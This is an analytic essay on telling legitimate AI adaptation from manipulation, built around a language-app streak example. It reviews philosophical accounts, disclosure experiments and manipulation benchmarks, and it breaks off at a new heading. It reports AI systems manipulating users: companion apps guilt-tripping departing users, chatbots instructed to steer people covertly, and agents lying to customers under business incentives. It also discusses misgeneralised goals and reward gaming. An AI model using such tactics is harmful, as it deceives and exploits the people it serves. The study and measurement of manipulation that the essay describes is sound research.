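# Telling legitimate adaptation from manipulation by what an AI system is optimizing

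## Adapting to a person and manipulating one

Chat assistants, recommender systems and notification systems adapt their output to the information they have or infer about the person using them. Most of this adaptation is ordinary service, as when a tutoring program brings back the verbs a learner keeps getting wrong. But the same ability lets a system find the words that will influence a particular person through guilt, loneliness or dislike of losing things, and then people start to speak of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that researchers dispute how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

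Suppose a user of a language-learning app writes that she may cancel her subscription. Two assistants give the same reply: "You have practiced every day for 90 days. Why not sleep on it?" Engineers optimized assistant A for the user's own learning goals and assistant B for renewals.

The reply is true and mild, and it leaves her free to cancel. From A, it may be what a good teacher tells a student who wants to quit after one bad lesson. From B, it may work on her reluctance to see a number drop to zero, and the delay may be worthwhile if some people who put off cancelling never do it. Nothing in the reply's text distinguishes these readings. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. If A and B would send this user this reply with the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one, and reading the reply, however closely, gives no evidence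 about which assistant sent it.

Other facts might distinguish assistant A from assistant B. A counterfactual test changes one condition and checks whether the behaviour changes with it. One test would change the user's situation, so that she wanted enough Portuguese for a holiday and has come home, or has joined an evening class and cannot afford both. A should let her go, while B has as much reason as ever to mention the streak. Another test would make the company earn the same whether or not she renewed, and check whether B stopped appealing to the streak. The useful cases are those where the goals of learning and renewal require different behaviour. A thousand transcripts from contented beginners who benefit from their paid subscriptions could leave A and B as hard to tell apart as one transcript does.

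In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held short scripted chats with six companion apps, ended each with a goodbye, and coded 200 replies per app for tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz across five commercial apps, and was zero on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. A single "You're leaving already?" could pass for friendliness. The gap between 59% and zero shows that the apps behave differently, though it doesn't establish why. The researchers attribute the gap to design intent, with Flourish built for wellness and the others for retention, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in more than its purpose.

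### Kinds of influence

Influence is a neutral word for any effect a system's output has on what a person believes, prefers, feels or does. If the learner looks at a chart of her progress and decides to practise more, the chart has influenced her.

Rational persuasion influences people through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with the persuader's aims in the open. The assistant might show her that her test scores have risen every month and that her exam is six weeks off. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny.

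A nudge changes how a choice is laid out without removing options or changing what they cost, as when the app lists "pause for a month" above "cancel". A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, may also nudge more patients into agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

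Deception aims to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. For example, the assistant tells the learner that cancelling will erase her vocabulary lists, when it won't. True statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. An app would be coercing a user if it withheld a certificate she needed for a visa until she renewed her subscription. Her reasoning would be sound, and she would renew because every alternative was unacceptable.

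A working definition of manipulation is influence that is open to objection but is neither coercion nor legitimate persuasion. An assistant clearly manipulates the learner if it infers that she is lonely and tells her that its cartoon mascot will be heartbroken without her. The Encyclopedia's list of everyday tactics includes guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. The definition needs the words "open to objection" because hardly anyone minds many kinds of non-rational influence. For example, people dress up for job interviews, and road-safety campaigns show wrecked cars to drivers who already know that texting at the wheel is dangerous. A theory of manipulation therefore has to identify what else makes influence manipulative, and philosophers have proposed bypassed reasoning, trickery and pressure.

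The streak reply does not clearly fit any of these categories. It contains nothing false and removes no options. "Sleep on it" is sound advice before many decisions. Ninety days of practice is some evidence that she cares about the language, but the streak count is also designed to be painful to lose.

### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that people tend to conflate when arguing about AI. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why.

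How someone defines manipulation and when they think it is wrong constrain each other. Someone who counts everything except rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Few people would accept that. Most philosophers also don't define manipulation as wrongful influence, because that would assume what a moral argument is supposed to establish. The Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from returning. Many would say that the friend did right on balance, but that an honest method would have been better had one been available. On that view, the tactic is still manipulation, but the good it does her outweighs what is bad about it.

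Suppose assistant A makes a learner feel guilty, and she later thanks it for her fluent Spanish. A's aim might mean that it did not manipulate her, or only that it manipulated her for a decent reason. Anyone who proposes to sort the two assistants by their objectives has to say which.

### What a system optimizes

In 2020 the language-app company Duolingo described the system that picks its daily practice reminders. The system tries many pre-written reminders, tracks how often each one leads a learner to complete a lesson, and gradually favours the most successful. The company began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. It compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner, because people with very long streaks will practise whatever message they get. It also lowered the scores of reminders a learner had seen recently, since novelty wears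 off.

This small system has all the essential parts. The reward is a number that scores each result, in this case by whether a lesson followed. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. In a chat assistant, the policy is inside a large neural network and covers any sentence the assistant might produce. Nobody writes out its rules or can simply read them from the network.

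The Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps whichever ones raise engagement. Although no part of the procedure mentions guilt or flattery, it could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. In its own post, Duolingo jokes that most people who swipe a reminder away have "probably felt a bit guilty in the process".

"What the system optimizes" can refer to three different things, and the description of assistants A and B was loose about which it meant.

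One is the operator's aim, what the company running the system wants from it. A company can want several things at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, researchers who built Duolingo's lesson-selection system write that the company often faced trade-offs between learning and engagement. Their new system, which predicts whether a learner will get a given exercise right, raised both in controlled tests, though they measured learning by how quickly people moved on to harder material in the app. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, lists "a saved cancellation" in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* among the results it can charge clients for. This makes assistant B's aim part of a contract, but we can't tell from it what reward, if any, Sierra's engineers train the agents on.

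The training objective is the reward or loss actually used. It is nearly always narrower than the aim, because it has to be measurable. The reminder data that Duolingo released for researchers record whether the user "converted within 2 hours", meaning that they finished a lesson in that time, but not whether they learned the language or renewed a subscription. So assistant A's makers might want people to learn, train on completed lessons, and end up with an assistant that steers everyone to short, easy ones. A company that cares only about renewals might train on exam results, hoping that people who pass will stay.

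The learned goal is what the trained system acts to bring about. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains this for systems trained by reinforcement learning, through trial, error and reward. Training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to rewarded actions, so a system that pursues reward for its own sake, one that pursues reward as a means to another goal, and one with a collection of habits tied to particular situations can all score equally well. An assistant trained on renewals might have learned to keep people subscribed by any means that works, to teach well because satisfied learners renew, or to mention the streak by reflex whenever the word "cancel" appears. Training also doesn't always find the behaviour that would earn the most reward. The essay suggests that many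 current models finish training without learning certain ways to game the reward because they never tried them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if systems pursuing them behave identically in every situation that training contains but differently in some situation outside it. A system *misgeneralises* its goal if it stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The paper shows that training may produce such a system when the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one. If every user in the assistant's training data were a beginner, for whom staying subscribed and learning more went together, "keep her subscribed" and "help her learn" would earn identical rewards. The training process could then not distinguish the two goals, just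 as an observer cannot from a single transcript. The goals would lead to different behaviour when a fluent speaker, with nothing left to learn from the app, wrote in to cancel.

### The thesis and the reason to doubt it

Proposed criteria for identifying manipulation fall into three groups. Process criteria concern how an influence works on a person, for example whether it deceives her or exploits a bias. Outcome criteria concern what the influence changed and whether she is worse off for it. Objective or intent criteria concern what the system is optimizing and whether it acts as it does because of the effect on her. Carroll and colleagues instead use four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Criteria from different groups can classify the same conversation differently. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues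 did not consistently predict how far it moved beliefs or behaviour.

The thesis is that manipulation is better identified by what a system is optimizing, and by how it would behave in different circumstances, than by the text it produces. The main argument for this is the case of the two assistants, whose texts are identical. A second, practical argument is that a company can forbid an assistant to mention streaks, but if the assistant is still optimizing for renewals, it has a strong incentive to find another sentence with the same effect.

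A bad objective doesn't always lead to bad conduct, and a good one doesn't always prevent it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents in eight domains, including subscription cancellation. Each model first had to show, in answer to a neutral question, that it knew what the customer was owed. It then received a private business objective that favoured denying the customer this, but no instruction to lie. Given the same operator objective, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in 52% to 54% of these conversations, while GPT-5.5 made none and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were practically the same when the prompt explicitly told them to lie.

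A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that the business objective came in the prompt, and that nobody had trained these models on denied refunds. The experiment is therefore evidence against judging a system by its operator's aim, but provides little evidence about the system's learned goal. In addition, the benchmark scores false claims, and assistant B's reply contains none.

The opposite case is harder to answer. Suppose assistant A's learned goal is exactly what its makers hoped for, the user's own progress in the language, and A learns that guilt gets people to practise. A will then use guilt, because it works and nothing in the goal rules it out. Even a benign system can have an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system which orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive, by design, to change students' beliefs, and would be useless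 without one. The defender can call A's guilt trips manipulation only by looking at how they work on the learner, which is a process criterion. Otherwise, the defender has to hold that the same guilt trip, sent to the same person, is manipulation when it serves renewals but not when it serves her Spanish.

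## Process criteria: how the influence works on the person

Assistant A's goal is good, so people who call its guilt trips manipulation are objecting to what guilt does to the learner's thinking. Process criteria judge any influence by how it affects the person's thinking, regardless of its goal or outcome. Most philosophical definitions of manipulation are process criteria, and so are the checklists researchers use to score chatbot replies.

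We can compare the definitions using three cases. The first two, already mentioned, are the streak reply and a doctor's choice between telling a patient that 90% survive an operation and that 10% die. In the third, a man who has just moved into a flat on his own searches for news about burglaries, and an alarm company's system picks an advertisement for him: "Burglars broke into 41 homes in your district last year." This is true, but the advertisement leaves out that the district has 30,000 homes and that burglaries there have halved in five years.

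### What philosophers have proposed

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason leaves out everyday cases such as guilt trips, whose targets think about what they have heard, often at length. The clearest example of bypassing reason would be subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where an unnoticed "Drink Coke" on a screen sends viewers off to buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its March 2026 revision, notes that people almost certainly exaggerate how well this works, and that everyday manipulation does not bypass reason to the same degree. Broadening the definition to all non-rational influence would cover too much, including emotional road-safety campaigns that hardly anyone minds. One could reply that emotions belong to good reasoning when they fit the situation, but deciding which emotional appeals fit is roughly the same problem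 as deciding which influences are manipulative.

More recent versions drop the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator exploits the target's own reasoning. The manipulator intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes guilt trips much better. If the learner renews because the app's mascot looked sad, she may have made a sensible choice, but for the wrong reason. However, "reasons" has several meanings. The learner may have a good reason to stop that she doesn't know about, such as a free course nearby, and she may also believe she has a reason when she doesn't. An evaluator applying Renzo's definition has to decide which kind of reason counts.

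Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their account fits framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting, as well as software that picks one message out of hundreds without the reader knowing there was a choice. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples, because they are hard to miss and people readily call them manipulative. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) makes the same objection and cites a paper on deceptive interface design by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

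Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence can say that the manipulator's intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad (2019) argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This covers the salesman who poses as a friend, but not the teenager who nags for a new phone, because his family knows what he wants.

Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond false beliefs to other faulty mental states. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it settles on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator on this account because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and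 unjustified jealousy. The account is appealing for AI systems because it allows a message to be judged manipulative even when every sentence in it is true.

Its supporters disagree about whose standards determine whether a mental state is faulty. Suppose a salesman who honestly believes that everyone needs flood insurance frightens a woman who lives on a hilltop. He has not manipulated her under Noggle's 1996 version, which defines manipulation as inducing a state that the *influencer* regards as faulty. He may have if, as Jason Hanna suggests, the state must in fact be faulty. The second reading is easier to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has to establish what the chatbot "regards" as a reasonable fear. It leaves open whether manipulation requires intention.

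Neither reading covers a friend who will sulk for a week unless he gets his way. His target has no false belief about the sulking and no disproportionate emotion; she just wants to avoid it. Pressure accounts take such cases as their model. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that refusal would upset him. The patient is unconvinced, and would find it awkward and difficult to refuse, though not overwhelmingly so. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion on a scale of force. Iago is a counterexample because he puts Othello under no pressure, so most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Even this claim needs a limit, because some pressure isn't manipulative. A friend who says she would be sad if you missed her wedding is putting some pressure on you, but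 she is also telling you something you ought to know. Joel Rudinow (1978) counted pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

Noggle's 2025 book tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty mental state. Pressure, Noggle argues, induces an *akratic* choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. An example would be the learner who has decided to cancel and still thinks she should, but renews to make the messages stop. But people also give in to nagging after correctly judging that the argument isn't worth an evening. They have made no mistake, yet most of us would still say that someone manipulated them. The Encyclopedia calls it an open question whether people will find this part of the theory convincing.

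The simplest remedy is to define manipulation as trickery or pressure. Cardiff University calls longer versions of this definition a "laundry list" and objects that a list can't explain why its items belong together or deserve the same moral response. It also objects that a list can give designers conflicting requirements, since being open about an influence might satisfy one item but cause the harm that another forbids.

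Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman (1995) argued that none of the features usually listed is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, including exploiting someone's vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what people expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these features. This account fits the untidiness of real cases, but two careful evaluators can weigh the features differently without either being wrong, which is a problem for a company that wants to know whether it may ship a product. Anne Barnhill (2022) makes the more practical suggestion that, for many purposes, whether an influence should be called manipulation matters less than which of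 its features prompted the charge and whether influence with that feature is a problem.

### The accounts applied

| Account | Streak reply | Alarm advertisement | "90% survive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No, she reads it and thinks about it | No | No, the patient still deliberates |
| Hidden influence | The number is in plain view; the purpose behind it may not be | Yes, if he doesn't know that his searches selected it | Yes, if he doesn't notice the framing |
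| Trickery | Only if she gives the number more weight than it deserves | Yes, his fear outruns the risk | Depends on which framing distorts his view of the risk |
| Pressure | Slight: cancelling now has a cost, the streak | No | No, unless he fears displeasing the doctor |
| Cluster of features | Somewhere in the middle | Close to a clear case | Close to ordinary medical talk |

The alarm advertisement fares worst, although it contains no false statement. Burglars entered 41 of the district's 30,000 homes, or about one in 730. A man who knew this would probably worry less, so the trickery account can use the change in his fear after he learns it as a measure. The advertisement informed him if his fear barely changes, but if his fear collapses, the advertisement worked by keeping his attention on the burgled homes and away from the rest.

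The doctor in the surgery case can say in her defence that she must tell the patient something, and that even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges argue that when some framing is inevitable, deliberately choosing the helpful one cannot be manipulation. The Encyclopedia answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into people, and uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The push isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. It seems right that inevitability doesn't settle the matter, but the doctor, unlike the man, isn't trying to harm anyone, so the comparison alone doesn't show that she has done wrong.

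A patient who would accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other is responding to something besides the odds, but the trickery account needs a baseline to establish which choice is mistaken. If "10% die" would have frightened him so much that he took in nothing else, "90% survive" might bring his fear closer to the real risk. Giving him both figures and asking him to explain the risk back would be a fair way to find out.

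The accounts barely help in judging the streak reply. Whether the user gives the number too much weight depends on facts about her, such as whether she is proud of the habit or merely afraid of seeing the streak reset to zero. None of these facts differs between assistants A and B, which send her the same words. Only Belohrad's version could distinguish them, because B may be passing off a renewal tactic as friendly advice. But that version depends on what the assistant is for, so it is no longer a process criterion.

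### The disclosure test

A common check based on these ideas is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it, and whether the influencer would still use it then. The first question is close to a definition by Alan Strudler (2005), who held that influence is manipulative if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The alarm advertisement seems to fail this check, since it would sell few alarms if it told people that they were seeing it because they had searched for burglaries, and that it had left out that burglaries are falling.

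Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested the first half in an experiment, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer everyone towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about money, and never to reveal this. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open a reply to see the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and which hidden motive it might serve. Everyone rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. On average, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without these disclosures and 3.3 points with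 them.

So most of this influence depended on people not knowing about it. In an earlier round of interviews, one user had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", which suggests that people can notice an attempt to influence them without recognizing the method. Disclosure lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to act on its advice, by 0.85 standard deviations compared with 0.52. About 40% of the messages that people sent in the disclosure group showed no resistance.

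The experiment doesn't show that disclosure can be used to distinguish manipulation from honest advice, because both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot. Warning people that a chatbot may be manipulative and tagging its sentences would presumably make honest advice less influential too. We can't say by how much without a group that received honest advice with the same warnings.

As a criterion, the test errs in both directions. Overt pressure passes easily, since the nagging teenager has disclosed everything and his nagging still works. Some subtler influences also work after they are explained. The learner may know that the company displays the streak because people hate to lose it, and still hate to lose it. The test can also fail an influence that seems harmless. Suppose a nurse asks a frightened boy about his dog to keep him from looking at the needle during an injection. If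 she told him why she was asking, he might look, so her question fails the test, though it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

The result also depends on how much one discloses. If the learner is told "This message mentions your streak," she learns only what she can already see. She might react quite differently to "We tried forty messages on people like you, and after this one the fewest cancelled." Anyone who applies the test has to choose a description, and a company has an incentive to choose the mild one.

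The second half of the test, whether the influencer would still use the tactic, doesn't separate assistants A and B either. Suppose we attach a disclosure to every mention of the streak. If the disclosure makes the reminder useless, both the assistant that pursues renewals and the one that pursues learning will drop it. If the reminder still works, both will keep it. Each is responding to whether the tactic serves its goal, so we learn about the learner's psychology but little about the assistant's purpose.

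Companies that build models have begun to address manipulation in their published documents. Akbulut and colleagues point to model cards, which describe a model at its release, and model specifications, which set out how it should behave, citing Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a disclosure test, a model should avoid influencing people in ways it would not be willing to tell them about. This rule is appealing because it needs no list of forbidden tactics, so it also covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet. But it requires the model to have an accurate account of why it wrote what it wrote. Suppose an assistant trained on subscription renewals has learned to mention a user's streak automatically whenever she writes "cancel". If asked why, it might sincerely answer that it wanted to encourage her. The company could disclose that such sentences earned reward because they kept people paying,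 but the assistant perhaps could not.

### From definitions to labels

To measure manipulation in thousands of conversations, evaluators need labels they can apply to text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, did much to turn the philosophy into such labels. They separate outcome harms, which come from the result of persuasion, from process harms, which come from the manipulation itself. They observe that AI companies' policies mostly address outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. But outcomes vary from person to person, so advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that process harms are less contested and easier to act on.

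They define a manipulative output as one that is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They then list six mechanisms of persuasion and the model features that contribute to each. For example, they list flattery and politeness under trust and rapport, fearmongering and gaslighting under manipulative strategies, and framing and cherry-picking under changes to the choice environment.

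This map covers persuasion in general, so not everything on it is manipulation. Politeness is included because it builds rapport, which can help good arguments as well as bad ones. El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in personalisation itself. Advice tailored to someone with a history of burnout might give them good reasons to take a break, while a person prone to anxiety may be easier to manipulate with frightening messages. The alarm advertisement is like the second example. Akbulut and colleagues later had a language model search chat logs for eight cues from the map, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, but their study was mainly about what people went on to believe and do.

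*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapted its list of behaviours from dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts are meant to draw out six behaviours, including favouring the developer's own products ("brand bias"), changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it ("sneaking") and befriending the user ("user retention"). Fourteen models answered each prompt once. Three language models judged all 9,240 replies, and three people labelled 1,680 of them as a check. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour being tested, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are now old and the prompts were adversarial, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people meet such replies in current products.

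Kran and colleagues measured agreement between the machine judges and the human labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall, the three judges scored a respectable 0.70 to 0.75, but agreement varied widely by category. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful content, such as an essay in praise of starvation diets, the category least related to manipulating the person in the chat. It was 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias, and 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy, depending on the judge. The Gemini judge also found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did, a possible sign of partiality.

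In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticize most benchmarks for scoring single replies, since manipulation builds up over a conversation. They describe one predecessor, *ChatbotManip* (2025), as covering eight strategies in four everyday settings, and extend the list to fifteen, from fabrication and false urgency to emotional blackmail. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a language model plays a user with a described personality and a dilemma, such as a purchase or career decision. The model under test receives a hidden performance target and a note of the user's weaknesses. It talks with the user for four turns and must write down how it plans to reach its target before each reply. GPT-4o then scores the whole conversation from 0 to 10 on every strategy, for a maximum total of 150.

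Of the thirteen models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, significantly more than each of the other nine. GPT-5.4 was among those nine, although it is one of the strongest of the thirteen in general ability. Two of the bluntest tactics, flatly denying what users say happened to them and insisting on an error after users point it out, never occurred in 13,000 conversations.

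Fourteen trained annotators, working in pairs, rescored 1,680 of the conversations. They scored so differently, with some giving totals from 0 to 120, that the researchers had to put everyone's scores on a common scale before comparing them with GPT-4o's. The correlation was then 0.459, which Yue and colleagues regard as strong evidence that GPT-4o is a reliable judge. It is strong evidence that the two sets of scores are related, but one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. GPT-4o's scores may be good enough for ranking models over a thousand conversations, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular user had been manipulated.

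In *CogManip*, the judge, GPT-4o, reads the tested model's private plan as well as its replies. Yue and colleagues instructed it that "one extra empathetic sentence" counts as manipulation if the model planned it as a strategy, and told it not to give zeros lightly. The judge could therefore score the same sentence differently in two conversations. It would have to give the streak reply some points after reading assistant B's plan ("delay her, most of them forget to cancel"), but might give the same reply from assistant A none. This makes *CogManip* a partial test of intent, using information that a reader of transcripts wouldn't normally have.

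Smith and colleagues found it hard to tag manipulative replies from the text alone, without that information. The chatbot had been instructed to manipulate, so there were many examples to find. Yet when two of the researchers labelled 100 replies separately, they reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers instead took the tags from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic it was about to use.

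Labellers can agree very closely in the right conditions. In the study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, two raters coded replies to users' goodbyes and reached agreement of 0.91 to 1 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, and the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. I suspect the goodbye made the coding easy. Once a user has said she is leaving, any reply that holds her back works against a wish she has just stated. In an open-ended conversation about money or a career, the labeller has to guess what the person wants before judging whether the reply subverts it.

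### What labels miss and what they wrongly flag

The sentence about 41 burglaries fits none of the six *DarkBench* categories, unless the chatbot that produced it was promoting its own maker. It doesn't obviously fit any of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues except the appeal to fear, and a plain crime statistic is a mild example of that. El-Sayed and colleagues' map does include cherry-picking, but to notice it a labeller must know what the message leaves out, which the transcript doesn't show. Fact-checking doesn't help either, because the sentence would pass.

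The streak reply would probably escape detection as well. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not cover every product. They say, for example, that confirmshaming, which means wording the option to decline so that choosing it feels shameful, may be common in models built to push subscriptions. More fundamentally, labeling the reply falls short because the reply's force comes from the app having counted her days since she joined three months ago. The assistant only had to mention the count. By setting up that count, the company arranged her situation, which philosophers distinguish from working on her mind, though they disagree about where the line falls.

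Someone who reads one conversation at a time can't see patterns across users. Suppose that 40% of the people who write in to cancel mention that they are lonely. One assistant brings up the streak in 30% of these conversations, regardless of the user. Another brings it up with 60% of the lonely users and 10% of the rest. Its overall rate is also 30%, and it uses the same messages. A benchmark that counts labelled messages would give the two assistants identical scores, although the second singles out the people who may find it hardest to leave. To detect the difference, an evaluator needs many conversations and a record of what the system knew about each user.

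The false alarms are easier to demonstrate because the benchmarks' own materials contain them. A sample *DarkBench* prompt for user retention comes from someone who has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to, and asks for encouraging words because they "could really use a friend right now". In their main text, Kran and colleagues define the behaviour as fostering friendship, "especially in ways that misrepresent the chatbot's nature". The question they gave the labellers omits that clause and covers any attempt to foster a sense of friendship that might lead to more use. A kind reply to this person is likely to get the label, and 77% of replies in the category did. Some of those chatbots no doubt posed as human or tried to create attachment, but the rate doesn't separate them from chatbots that were just kind to someone who asked for it.

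*CogManip* has a similar problem with neutrality. One of its fifteen strategies, "strategic sandbagging", means pretending to be neutral while hiding a preferred conclusion. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for fostering dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its sandbagging score rose. They acknowledge that the rise may reflect cautious phrasing more than harmful manipulation. Across the benchmark, simulated users also kept their own judgement better when sandbagging scores were higher. The sandbagging score therefore seems to measure actual restraint at least some of the time.

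Honest appeals to emotion cause the same confusion. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had chest pains since morning but doesn't want to make a fuss, and it answers, "This could be a heart attack, and people die from waiting." The answer appeals to fear, creates urgency and overrides his stated preference, but it is right. Whether the appeal to fear is manipulative depends on whether the fear fits the danger, which is the trickery account's condition, and on whether it leaves him better or worse able to decide, which is the third part of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. A label that records only an appeal to fear omits both conditions, which are the difficult ones to check.

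These errors would matter more if developers trained models on the labels. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models against *DarkBench* to remove dark patterns. Training on the current user-retention label would tend to make a model colder towards the person with the terrible day, but would not teach it to mention the other 29,959 homes.

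## Outcome criteria: what the influence changes

Outcome criteria judge the alarm advertisement by whether the man who saw it buys an alarm he hardly needs or just closes the page. On the strong version, an influence is manipulative only if it leaves the person worse off than they would have been without it. On a weaker version, other criteria can define manipulation, but it is worth preventing because of its bad outcomes.

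The strong version is a poor definition. The friend who keeps a woman from returning to an abusive partner leaves her better off, so on this version the friend has not manipulated her. And if being worse off were also sufficient, a doctor who honestly recommended a sensible operation would have manipulated the patient if the operation went wrong. The weaker version is easier to defend. It also resembles the approach of the EU's AI Act, which, as Akbulut and colleagues note, prohibits certain techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Both versions require someone to define "worse off" and determine which people meet that definition.

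### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted account of harm. An action harms someone if, all things considered, she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula, which in simplified form is:

harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U* measures how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences. "Actual" is what happened after the action, and "default" is what would have happened to the same person after some default action. The formula takes an expected value because nobody knows for certain what would have happened. Negative differences count as zero, so a possible gain never cancels a possible loss. Benefit uses the same formula with the subtraction reversed, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average difference the action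 makes to *U*.

A medical example shows why the average outcome isn't enough. Suppose half of the people with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. The expected harm is therefore zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, and treatment 2's larger expected benefit, 0.4 compared with 0.3, offsets that harm. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

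Messages to departing customers can differ in the same way. Suppose that of every 1,000 customers who write in to cancel, one message persuades 100 to stay, all of whom would have regretted leaving. Another persuades 300, of whom 200 would have regretted leaving and 100 keep paying for an app they never open. If avoiding a regret does as much good as a wasted subscription does harm, the two messages have the same average benefit, but only the second harms anyone.

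A company couldn't discover this by comparing averages, however many customers it had, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. In the medical example, a perfect trial would find that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures fit both a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived without it and one that kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have lived. To narrow the range of possible deaths, we need a causal model of how the treatment affects different patients. For a message, that means knowing something about why it works on the people it influences, so even a pure outcome criterion needs some information about the process.

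### Compared with what?

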